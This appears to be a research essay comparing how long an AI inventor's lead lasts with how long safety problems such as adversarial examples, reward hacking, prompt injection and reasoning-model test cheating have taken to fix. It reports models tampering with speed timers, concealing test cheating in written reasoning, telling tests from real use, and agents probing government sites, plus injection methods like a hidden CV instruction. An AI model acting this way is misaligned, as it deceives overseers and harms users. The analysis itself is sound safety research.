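| Rivals recognise it | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |
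| Rivals rebuild it | 1–4 | 2–6 | 0–6 |
| Final training run | 0–0.5 | 1–3 | 0–0.5 |
| **Total until a rival has it working** | **2–10** | **7–23** | **1–27** |
| Rival releases it | 0–2 | 1–4 | 0–2 |
| **Total until a rival has released it** | **2–12** | **8–27** | **1–29** |

The low total assumes that every stage is short, and the high total assumes that every stage is long, so the real range is probably narrower. The usable time is the total minus the time that recognition and handover take.

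AlexNet is the model for how a cheap method spreads when its inventor publishes it immediately. Even an inventor in a hurry needs a month or more to check a result and write it up. Google had a copy of AlexNet within five months of publication and a product two months later. A shared test like ImageNet helps others recognize a breakthrough sooner, and public code helps them rebuild it faster.

The costly method stays secret for between four months, as with GPT-3, and at most ten, as with o1. Rivals take longer to rebuild it without a paper, and a large training run can take three months. GPT-4 falls within the range estimated for the inventor's total lead, since rivals needed 16 to 19 months from the end of its training to match it. Of the three inventors, this one has the longest guaranteed lead, because even a rival that understands the method at once still has to train a large model.

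The last column is mostly guesswork because no case in the table involves a small team that kept a cheap method secret. The figure of 1 to 18 months is Cottier's range for independent discovery. The lead ends after a month if another group finds the method that soon, but it could exceed two years if the secret lasts 18 months and rivals then have to rebuild the method from a few hints.

The nearest real example is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, co-founded after leaving OpenAI. When he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, the company had raised $3 billion and had no product, and one of his co-founders had already left for Meta. Sutskever believes that people learn by some principle today's AI lacks. He has opinions on what it is, but said that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail." Outsiders can't tell whether the company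 has already made a breakthrough.

Sutskever also told Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does. Rivals would not learn from a release how the method works, he said, but they would learn that "something different is possible, and that is information."

Sutskever pointed out that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's. Showing that an idea works takes few chips, but building the best system with it may take many. A small team could therefore invent a method in secret and lose its lead as soon as a company with far more chips learned of it.

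### Byrnes's case for a very sudden breakthrough

Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be so cheap and improve so fast that everyone, including its inventor, will have very little time. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, looks much the same throughout and seems to run one general learning method. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also describe the rest of the body. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet and that language models don't have.

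Byrnes guesses that a system using this method could train to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the training compute of language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would take ten Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, a little over three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use about that many chips and finish in "maybe a couple weeks." Tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could build such a system once they knew how, so watching the largest computing centres would do little good.

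Byrnes estimates that turning a seemingly irrelevant system into superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same step takes millions. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before the system impresses anyone. He thinks the step to superintelligence would then take at most two years and could happen within a single training run.

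If these figures are right, a small inventor would struggle to keep its lead. If the remaining work takes 30 person-years and divides evenly, a team of ten needs three years, while a company that learns the idea and assigns 300 researchers to it needs about five weeks. Research never divides that evenly, but a large rival could still start long after the inventor and finish first.

Byrnes thinks a single group could deliberately slow down only if it were far ahead, kept its method very secret and spent its lead on testing. He thinks this would gain months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. Secrecy would keep outsiders from assessing the risks or helping with safety research. It may also come too late, because the researchers Byrnes worries about most are already publishing their small experiments.

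### What the critics answered

Byrnes's critics mostly dispute how suddenly the method would become powerful. In the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that a weaker version of any new method will come first, probably combined with language models, and will need far more computing power than the finished version. The commenter expects someone with a large cluster of chips to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter gives a 3 per cent chance that, before any larger group has powerful AI, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

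This critic takes sudden jumps seriously, giving a 10 per cent chance that one worth at least two years of normal progress will happen before AI can do all AI research by itself. But a simple idea can take years to develop. The critic notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years of work to get from that core to today's systems.

The critic estimates that AlphaZero, Byrnes's own comparison, needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to get far beyond the best human at Go as it did to reach a skilled human's level. If ten chips were enough to train Byrnes's system to a skilled human's level, then at the same ratio, training it far beyond that level in the same time would take 300 to 3,000 chips. Many companies could afford that many, but far fewer than could afford ten.

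Another commenter argues that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain's method was probably built up from separate improvements, perhaps 20, each useful without the rest. An inventor who had found five would have a somewhat clever system and would still need years to find the other 15. Someone replied that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

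Byrnes accepts that weak versions will come first, but he expects them to be worse than existing language models, so hardly anyone will pay attention until the method is nearly finished. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, because it would only reproduce what language models already do.

Earlier cases partly support both sides. Most researchers ignored convolutional networks for decades and then adopted them within a year, which fits Byrnes's picture of a neglected method that suddenly matters. AlphaGo went from beating a professional to beating one of the world's best players in five months. Image recognition took longer, with networks needing three years after AlexNet to make fewer errors than a trained person on the ImageNet test. Going from impressive to superhuman in two years would therefore not be unusual for a single task, but Byrnes predicts it for nearly all tasks at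 once, and no earlier case comes close to that.

If the critics are right that there will be useful intermediate versions, rivals will learn from each one that the method works, and the inventor's lead will shrink to the few months shown in the table. If Byrnes is right, there will be no such versions to alert rivals, and nearly the whole lead will be hidden. The inventor might then have longer without competition, but for much of that time nobody, perhaps including the inventor, would recognise that the system was dangerous.

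### If the largest companies get there first

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a new paradigm would delay dangerous AI much less than people hope. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. One way to write it is

chance of waiting more than *t* years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The age of a paradigm gives a crude estimate of when its successor will arrive, without requiring a judgment about how hard the next idea is. The transformer is nine years old, so by this method there is an even chance that a successor of the same importance will take more than nine more years. The chance that it will take more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that it will arrive within three. For modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance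 of a successor within about five years.

Alexander's remarks about what happens after the invention matter more for the inventor's lead. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies now have the chips, so any leading lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. A new architecture would then probably reach a mass product in less than the 28 months the transformer took.

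Alexander also expects companies to ignore new paradigms while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, then resume progress from where it had stalled. Several companies would be testing many of the same public ideas at the same time, on similar chips, so the first to succeed might be only weeks ahead, as Anthropic was with Mythos.

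This picture fits the present industry better than Byrnes's does, but it assumes that someone has already proposed the right idea. If no one has, whoever thinks of it gets a longer lead, because nobody else is testing it.

### AI that does AI research

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that will be as big a gain as the transformer was, and that he would use AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's earlier confidence. The search for a new paradigm may be partly automated, as Altman suggests, and the leading companies have the best tools for it.

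AI companies already get to use their own models first. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent Codex, calling GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release. Sottiaux's team brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Liberty notes that this did not make research 3.1 times as fast, because other parts of the job then hold it up. In September, days after Astra came out, OpenAI announced that a still stronger unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents, had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If the proof is correct, it will weaken Byrnes's claim that language models will remain research aids like a search engine.

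Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than the method spreads. Suppose a leader is *L* months of ordinary research ahead. AI makes the leader's research *a* times as fast and the rival's *b* times as fast. The rival reaches the leader's present position after

*L* / *b* months

and in that time the leader does another *a* × *L* / *b* months' worth of research.

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and starts working three times as fast as before, while the rival works twice as fast. The rival matches the leader's original system after six months instead of 12. By then the leader has done another 18 months of research, measured at the original speed, and the rival needs nine months to catch up on that. Each further round of catching up takes one and a half times as long as the one before. If both work three times as fast, perhaps because the rival can buy the leader's model, every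 round takes four months.

So automated research can increase the leader's advantage and still shorten the time until a rival has something equally dangerous. If the first version of a new system is dangerous, the inventor in this example has lost half its lead. Later leads grow only if the inventor keeps its best research tools to itself, which means giving up sales. AI could also speed up safety research, so six months might allow much more than six months' work. Byrnes doubts this would help with his paradigm. He thinks that by the time such a system was good enough to contribute to safety research, inventing superintelligence would be far easier for it.

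Public results do not yet show any company's lead growing. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 report, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 2.7 per cent, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Google also recovered within months of falling behind. But a growing lead would appear first in unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out.

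### Breakthroughs missing from the table

The table lists only methods that worked and that outsiders heard about. If a company has kept a powerful method secret for three years, its lead isn't in the table, so the typical lead may be longer than the table suggests. Secrets can last that long, as when Britain kept the magnetron from Germany for 36 months.

A few missing cases would not change the result much. Adding three secret methods with leads of over a year would raise the median time to parity from about six months to eight and a half. The median would exceed a year only if there were nearly as many long-kept secrets as cases in the table. That seems unlikely because so many researchers change employers, though nobody can check.

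Hidden work by rivals distorts the times in the other direction, making the inventor's lead look longer than it was. Before ChatGPT came out, outsiders did not know that Anthropic had Claude running. Rivals may have had similar unannounced systems in other cases.

Famous systems also attract the most imitators. Dozens of teams had a reason to copy AlexNet, but a method that only its inventors believe in might go uncopied for years, as image diffusion did after 2015. The table counts from when each method became impressive, which we know only in hindsight. An inventor who counts from the day a method first works might have several years before the first rival appears, but won't know at the time how many remain.

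The biggest gap in the table is that it contains no inventor who found a fundamentally new way to build AI and tried to keep it secret. Most of the recent cases are language models, where rivals already had the staff, the software and much of the method. AlexNet, the transformer and image diffusion were closer to new paradigms, but their inventors published them. The nearest case is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind at first described only in outline.

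## How long safety problems have taken to find and fix

Whether a lead of six months or two years is long enough depends on how long the safety work takes. For four well-known problems, we can date when the method appeared and when someone reported the problem, and we can describe how far researchers have got with it since.

Safety problems are much easier to reduce than to solve. Willison (2025) wants a security fix to work every time people apply it correctly, and argues that a defence that worked 99 per cent of the time would leave any database unsafe. By that standard, all four problems are still open.

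### Adversarial examples

Fourteen months after AlexNet won its contest, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that almost invisible changes to pictures could make AlexNet classify them all as ostriches. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, was a co-author.

Instead of adjusting the network's weights, as in training, Szegedy's team adjusted the picture to minimise

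*c* × |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

*x* is the picture, *r* is the change to it, *l* is the wrong label the team wanted, and *c* is a constant that penalises large changes. The loss is low when the network gives the altered picture that wrong label. The method worked on every picture the team tried. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Many altered pictures also fooled networks the team had trained separately, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

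A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. Suppose a neuron adds up 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes each input by 0.03 can shift the total by about 9 if every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.2. They also tested a partial remedy, adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with the right labels to the training data.

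Progress since then has been slow. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares networks on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. An ordinary network labels 95 per cent of them correctly, but none if an attacker can change each colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range. Under attack, the best of the 2020 networks shown in detail gets 60 per cent right, and one from 2023 gets 71 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because someone may find a stronger attack. Salvatore and colleagues think networks are vulnerable because they put far too many inputs into each category. Real photographs of cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the inputs that an ordinary network confidently labels as cats vary in about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Almost any picture therefore has a near-copy that the network would label as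 a cat.

### Reward hacking in games

In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's program found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

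This was three years after DeepMind's Atari paper, though the general problem was older. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes an earlier case in which a circuit designed by simulated evolution picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

The same paper proves that choosing the stand-in more carefully can't be a general solution. It calls a stand-in unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise its score while lowering the true reward. If a program can mix its actions at random in any proportion, an unhackable stand-in must either rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or reward all behaviour equally, which makes it useless. Other stand-ins can be unhackable if the program has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

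### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat going in circles. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a working method for training with such feedback. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network learned from their choices and supplied the reward, as ChatGPT's reward model later did. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, though nobody had written a reward for that task.

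The method reached a product through InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first deployed a test version in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default for customers on 27 January 2022, 55 months after the robot paper. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first use in a product of its alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend.

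For much of that time, there was no suitable model to apply the method to. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and customers were trying an instruction-following version eight months later. The method also needed little extra training, using less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of the original training. It lowered scores on some language tests, but mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training text mostly prevented that. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to adopt the method, because people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

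Learning from preferences made reward hacking less common but did not end it. When Christiano's team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, one program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so the rallies never ended. Nine years later, *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models and found severe failures in some categories. A chatbot can still raise its score with a longer or more polished answer that is no more accurate.

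### Prompt injection

Developers who build on a language model often put their own instructions and outside text, such as an email, into a single prompt. The model predicts what comes next and has no reliable way to separate the instructions from the outside text, so an attacker can hide instructions in that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

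Riley Goodside demonstrated a prompt injection attack on GPT-3 in September 2022, and Willison (2022) named this kind of attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. GPT-3 was 28 months old by then, and other companies had built products on it. That week, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot to threaten the American president. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" The problem was public 11 weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its mass-market product.

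Simple attacks now rarely work on the best models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, but success rates were low, from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser tests.

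Such low rates are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 0.5 per cent chance of success would have a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 200 tries. Real attempts are not independent, but repeating them still raises the chance of success. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 tries, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

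Attackers can also adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with the attack revised after each failure. Fixed attacks had succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks, but the revised ones succeeded on 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against five other models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also found a weakness in Opus 5, which was not among those models. On one of its two test sets, fixed attacks on Opus 5 never worked. Attacks that steered it towards a wrong result close to the user's own task worked 16.5 per cent of the time within three tries, and attacks with a harmful goal worked 4.1 per cent of the time.

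David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, because every defence so far is meant to impose a distinction that language models don't make.

### Reasoning models

Reward hacking returned with reasoning models, which learn from rewards for correct final answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests, but has not tested, that this happens because a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation, while giving up earns nothing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 using only reinforcement learning. V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 per cent and R1-Zero at 13.9 per cent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey.

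METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported several cases in 2025 of models using cached answers or tampering with the timer that measured their speed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) dates METR's main report to 5 June 2025, almost nine months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

Written reasoning should make a model easier to check, because a person or another program can read it, but researchers knew before o1 that a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four small models on programming tasks, and all four learned to cheat the tests. Telling them not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. In one version of the experiment, the written reasoning concealed about 30 per cent of the cheating by two of the models and nearly all of it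 by the other two, though nobody had trained them to hide it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss those cases, but one that also checks the code might catch them.

### Comparing the delays with the leads

| Problem | Method announced | Months until a rival matched it | Months until someone reported the problem | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | AlexNet, October 2012 | 13 | 14 | Reduced, open after 13 years |
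| Reward hacking in games | DeepMind's Atari program, December 2013 | No clear date | 36 | Reduced, open after 10 years |
| Prompt injection | GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 | 28 | Reduced, open after 4 years |
| Reward hacking in reasoning models | o1 preview, September 2024 | 4–8.5 | At most 9 | Open after at least 18 months |

Rivals had matched AlexNet and GPT-3 before anyone publicly described each system's safety problem. The order is unclear for o1, because some reports of its problem came earlier in 2025 than METR's, and the date when a rival matched it depends on the test used. If a new paradigm followed this pattern, its inventor could lose the lead before learning what was wrong with the system.

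Finding a first remedy took less time than finding the problem. Researchers developed adversarial training a year after the first report of adversarial examples, and learning from preferences six months after the boat example. Large, measured improvements took far longer. Raising accuracy under attack from zero to 71 per cent took about ten years, and building models that resist most simple prompt injections took about four.

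These four problems are famous partly because they lasted, so they make safety work look slower than it usually is. In the seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI greatly reduced several problems it already knew about. A new paradigm that fails in familiar ways might need months of work rather than years. But in the earlier illustrations, the inventor of a cheap, openly published method had a lead of only 2 to 10 months. The inventor of an expensive, secret one had 7 to 23 months, which still would not have been enough to solve any problem in the table.

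### Whether more effort would have helped

Some of these problems may have stayed open because too few people worked on them, which is at least partly true of reward hacking. Five years after the boat example, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) still found "little systematic work" on when reward hacking happens. An inventor who assigned most of a company's staff to such a problem might well make faster progress.

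Lack of effort is a poor explanation for why the other two older problems persist. Researchers have worked on adversarial examples for more than a decade, and companies spend heavily on stopping prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts against it. More of the same work may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

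The low number of incidents is also consistent with companies being able to tolerate these problems. A mislabelled holiday photograph does little harm, and OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. Such tolerance explains why companies released products with known flaws, but not why researchers who wanted a complete fix failed to find one. The inventor of a dangerous system would have a stronger motive to fix its flaw, but could not safely release the system until then.

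Tolerance can also slow the spread of a working fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. Yet David C notes that attacks first described in the 1990s peaked around 2010, and that safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. In the formula for usable time, this delay is part of *h*, the handover to other developers. An inventor with a complete fix could not assume that rivals would adopt it within months.

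Some problems may also be hard to work on early because they appear only when many people use a system. Prompt injection partly fits this description, since it became dangerous once companies fed GPT-3 text from strangers, and someone outside OpenAI publicised it. But the attack needed only a typed sentence, so OpenAI's staff could probably have found it in 2020 if they had thought to look. Researchers, rather than users, found adversarial examples and the circling boat. An inventor could therefore find some of these problems before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this is getting harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

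## What a safety-focused inventor could do with a few months

The inventor of a new paradigm probably could not solve a hard safety problem before rivals caught up. It could still use a few months to reduce known dangers, help others prepare or try to slow its rivals. How much it can accomplish depends partly on how much of its lead the safety work uses up.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is what a company gives up to make a system safe. The company spends money when it runs a second program to check everything the first one writes, loses performance when its model refuses harmless questions, and loses time when it postpones a release for more testing. The tax can also be negative, meaning that safety training brings a net gain. For example, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, which had this training, to those of the full GPT-3.

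For an inventor in a race, the time matters most:

margin = *L* − *T*

*L* is the lead in months and *T* is the tax in months, so the margin is *L* − *T*. With a lead of nine months and a tax of six, the inventor has a safe version three months before a rival has an equivalent system. If the margin is negative, the inventor must either cut the safety work short or let the rival go first.

The inventor knows neither number. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 months behind. The average lead is still nine months, but the rival has a one-in-five chance of arriving after three months, halfway through the safety work. With three such rivals, only the shortest lead matters. If they progress independently, the chance that at least one arrives after three months is 49 per cent, and the shortest lead averages 5.4 months. The average margin therefore falls from three months to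 slightly below zero. Real rivals tend to be early or late together, so the true average margin would lie between these two figures.

The value of a lead also depends on where it came from. If the inventor is ahead because its rivals have slowed down, everyone gains time to prepare. If it is ahead because it has sped up, the dangerous system arrives sooner, and rivals may see its success and speed up too. A lead based on having more chips survives a leak of the method, unlike one based on secrecy. A month's lead is also more useful late in development, when researchers can study a system close to the dangerous one. They could have learned little about such a system from the first transformers, which only translated sentences.

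### What could force a redesign

In July 2017 Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI wrote the list later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagines a company that has a system very good at general learning, and that could get the system to improve itself within a year if the company ignored the consequences. He asks what might force the company to stop and rebuild large parts of the system.

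The company may want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but find that nobody can read its thoughts. It may stop the system from thinking about how to deceive people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. One internal process may come to dominate the others as the system grows. If the plan exposes the system to hostile people, the company may find that it is easy to trick. Soares expects several of these repairs to take many months each. He compares them to adding a feature to Twitter, which is far harder than adding it to a Twitter clone written in an afternoon. Quick patches are dangerous because a team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually silence its alarms without fixing the cause.

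Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky conclude that a careful group needs a lead of more than a year, including any ideas it has kept unpublished, and enough security to avoid losing that lead immediately. They expect that, by default, less careful groups will overtake the careful one.

Few AI breakthroughs have given anyone a lead that long. But the list is a brainstorm, and Soares later called it narrow. It names things that could go wrong without estimating how likely they are. One worry was that an early system would know too little psychology to ask people useful questions, but ordinary chatbots now do this well. The worry about trickery is still reasonable, since developers can't fully prevent prompt injection.

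A shorter lead might be enough if the inventor didn't have to build one perfect system before anybody else. Careful developers would then only need to stay strong enough together to contain the careless ones. They could begin with limited systems that have no ambitious goals, use some to check the work of others, and have the trusted ones look for security holes and do safety research. Each step would give them more time for the next. This is more hopeful than Soares's view, but it requires careful developers to control a large share of the most advanced AI and to tell a safe system from one that has only learned to pass their tests.

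### Putting the lead into research

The most direct use of a lead is to move people onto safety. When Anthropic postponed its next large training run in November 2026, it also reassigned more than 100 technical staff who had worked on training models and running them efficiently, many of them to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Whether this helps depends on the problem, since some problems, such as adversarial examples, have resisted more than a decade of competent work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

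The new system might do much of the safety research itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, considers this essential because human safety researchers are too few and too slow. If the system made the work three times as fast, a six-month delay for safety would shrink to two months. But the inventor would be relying on the system before knowing whether it can be trusted. The inventor could start by giving it tasks whose results people can check, such as finding attacks that get past its own safeguards. Its judgments about whether a safety argument is sound would be much harder to check. Meanwhile, a rival with a copy could use it to speed up research on making the system more powerful.

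Publishing the safety methods while keeping the capability secret would help rivals build safer copies when they catch up. Amodei expects competition to encourage this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

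An inventor can share a safety method while keeping the capability secret only if the two can be separated, and often they can't. Learning from human preferences, for example, began as safety research and became a large part of what made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A safety technique for a new architecture may also be impossible to explain without describing the architecture. An inventor could share such a technique privately with rivals that already have the architecture, but by then most of the inventor's lead would be gone.

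### Slowing down alone

Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down but stays in front, and dropping out of the race, in which it slows down even though others will pass it. A developer can burn a lead without anyone else's agreement, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but has no control over what the remaining developers build.

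Anthropic tried something like the first with its original chatbot in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. In the second half of 2026, both companies slowed down in several ways.

| Step | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking |
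| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic waits before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | An experiment with a rule that Amodei wants in law |

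OpenAI explained its August decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources to safety. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made stronger safeguards a condition of release. Astra was on sale within days, so the safeguards delayed its release by weeks at most.

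The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes agents behaving unexpectedly towards government websites. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was running frontier training without live internet access and had built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Short pauses can give a company enough time to build better containment, but not enough to change what a model tries to do once it gets out.

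OpenAI lost time by pausing, and there is no sign that its rivals waited. Google gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed. OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong on its own computers, so the pause is not evidence that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei says its purpose is to better secure the company's weights and improve alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei puts these companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

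The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has modelled how much time this gains. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The gain is small because only one large training run is held up, while other research continues and makes the eventual run more productive. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, it would postpone the complete automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland estimates that the legal minimum Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

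So Amodei can be right that a six-week delay sets Anthropic back a lot, even if Lifland is right that it hardly postpones the danger. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead and postpone the danger by only two or three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are harder to steal by the end of it, but outsiders can't yet judge whether they will be.

They also can't easily judge how real the delay is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a trick. The reassignment of staff suggests that Anthropic is making a real sacrifice. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, is unimpressed by sacrifices of this size. In September, he pointed out in *Okay, But Who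 Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States' position allowed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. If he is right, a company could not make the risk very small just by using its lead to slow down.

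### Warning defenders and governments

An inventor can also give other people time to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help those who repair software more than those who attack it. Anthropic used its lead with Claude Mythos this way by giving selected organisations access first.

Giving defenders first access works best when the danger has a specific fix and someone is responsible for making it. The defenders also need to finish before attackers get an equivalent system, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the vulnerability was, as it did when GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. It's less clear who should get first access if the danger is that the system might act against its owners. Other laboratories could study the problem, but they are also the most able to copy the method.

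The inventor could tell a government, which would have the power to stop rivals. But this would also add people who might leak the secret, and officials might prefer to build the system themselves. The American government's lead with the atomic bomb ended in an arms race after the Baruch Plan failed.

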